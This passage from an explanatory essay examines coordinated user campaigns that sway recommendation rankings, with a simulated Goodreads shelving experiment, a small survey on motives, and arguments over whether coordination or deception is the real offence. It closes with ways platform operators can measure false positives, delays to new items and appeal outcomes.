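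The model did much worse with niche books. The researchers picked ten authors whose books it rarely recommended correctly when the alternatives were by popular authors. They then simulated a campaign by 80% of the readers whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most-shelved books. Each member added a new book by one of the ten authors to their shelf, along with older books by one, three or seven of those authors.

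The table shows how often the model recommended an author's new book to test readers who had really shelved it, for five of the ten authors and for all ten together.

| Author | Test readers | Without the campaign | With one older book added |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.A. Holt | 26 | 58% | 96% |
| Allan Stratton | 21 | 10% | 100% |
| Julie Mayhew | 18 | 33% | 94% |
| Matthew Crow | 15 | 7% | 100% |
| Edwidge Danticat | 15 | 7% | 93% |
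| All ten authors | 149 | 32% | 97% |

Without the campaign, the model did worse than chance for these readers, since random choices would have included the right book half the time. Adding seven older books worked no better than adding one. The share of test readers who got at least one correct book fell by no more than 0.2%, although this measure is so lenient that a real loss could go undetected.

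The main weakness is the size of the group, since no real campaign will recruit 80% of mainstream readers. The playlist experiment, by contrast, found effects from a few hundred playlists in a million. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to work as well, but the need to retrain the model limited how many sizes they could try. Their experiment also had only 10 to 26 test readers per author. It shows that a campaign can correct a model's neglect of niche authors, but gives little idea of how many people that would take.

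Their survey of 100 US users, from May 2025, suggests that the motive is common. Thirty-two had engaged with or avoided something to influence what other people saw. Of the 20 who had engaged for this reason, 16 described promoting people or sources they liked or morally supported. Of the 20 who had avoided something, eight wanted to keep harmful material from spreading. The sample was small and came from a paid research panel. The questions also covered people acting alone, so 32% is not an estimate of how many take part in organised campaigns.

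### Is coordination itself the offence?

One view is that coordination is a legitimate way for users to influence a powerful platform, because they have few others. They can't inspect most rankings or vote on how they work, and one person's clicks change almost nothing. Fedorova and colleagues cite TikTok users who believed the platform suppressed marginalised creators and organised to boost those creators. In their model, honest engagement alone left the minority with songs they didn't like, which gives this view some support.

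Critics reply that a ranking is useful because it combines many separate judgements, and an organised group overrides the judgements of people who didn't organise. The groups that organise best have free time and good leaders, and they may not be the ones the ranking has neglected. Any item they move up the ranking also pushes another item down.

A middle view holds that deception is the offence, and platforms' rules on inauthentic behaviour mostly take this position. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), citing Facebook's policy posts, argues that most of what manipulation campaigns share isn't provably false and would be acceptable if it came from authentic audiences. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) separates deception from coordination, since a single fake account can deceive people without coordinating with anyone. Rules against deception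 are hard to enforce. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have become good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones.

The views lead to different answers in practice.

When fans stream a song on repeat, the case for distortion is strong because a chart has a fixed number of places, and repeated plays by a few thousand fans can push out songs that more people chose. The case for leverage is weak if the singer is already famous. Under the deception view, muted plays are false but audible ones are genuine, however many there are, so a devoted group could fill the chart as long as they kept the sound on. Limiting how many plays count per person deals with this better than a rule about honesty.

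**Readers who boost marginalised authors** offer the best case for leverage, at least if the ranking neglects those authors. In the Goodreads test, the main beneficiaries were readers who already wanted the books. The distortion argument still applies to equally neglected authors who have no campaign. The deception view is awkward here, because shelving a book with no plan to read it sends a false signal from a real account, and a rule strict enough to forbid muted streams would forbid this too.

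**A boycott by reviews.** Suppose people who bought a game give it bad reviews because of how its publisher treats staff. They have little other influence over the publisher, and they deceive nobody if they state their reason. But a shopper who only wants to know whether the game is fun gets a misleading score, and a small studio could lose sales over something its publisher did. Letting shoppers choose whether the score includes the boycott, as Steam does with excluded reviews, would suit both sides. If the reviewers invent faults or have never played the game, the operator has grounds to discount their reviews under all three views.

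Deception is therefore a good test for punishing accounts but a poor one for setting a ranking, because honest fans can distort a chart and readers sending slightly dishonest signals can improve recommendations. The ranking should depend more on whether people outside the group like the item being promoted, which an operator can test by showing it to a random sample of them. If they respond well, the operator should keep recommending the item to similar people and find out why the system had missed it.

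### What an operator can measure

**False positives by user group.** An operator should calculate the share of ordinary users it wrongly flags separately for new accounts, small communities, different languages and unverified people. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Ordinary users | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established accounts | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| New accounts | 50,000 | 2,000 | 4.0% |
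| All | 1,050,000 | 7,000 | 0.7% |

The overall rate looks fine, but new accounts are eight times as likely to suffer a mistake. Reviewers can estimate these rates by checking random samples from each group. A small sample proves little, because even if reviewers find no mistakes among 300 ordinary users, the true rate could still be about 1%. The operator can also run the detector on communities known to be genuine, as Vargas and colleagues did with politicians and researchers.

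To measure how much a defence delays new items in reaching their audience, the operator can apply it to a random half of them and compare how long items in each half take to reach, say, 100 listeners who play the item to the end and save it. It should compare unknown creators separately from famous ones, who bring an audience with them. It also has to include items that never reach 100 listeners. Otherwise, a defence that kept every slow starter from reaching 100 would appear to shorten the average time, because only the fast items would be counted.

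**Results of appeals.** The operator should record how many people appeal, how many succeed and how long they wait, again by group. The success rate alone can mislead. Suppose a platform restricts 10,000 accounts, 500 owners appeal and 200 win. The platform was wrong in 40% of the appealed cases, but that proves mistakes in only 2% of all cases. Many people don't appeal because they don't know how, don't expect to win or have already left. If reviewers checked a random sample of the other 9,500 cases and found that 10% were wrong, the platform would have about 950 more mistakes to correct. People whose signals the ranking has quietly discounted can't appeal unless somebody tells them, so the operator needs to sample those cases too.
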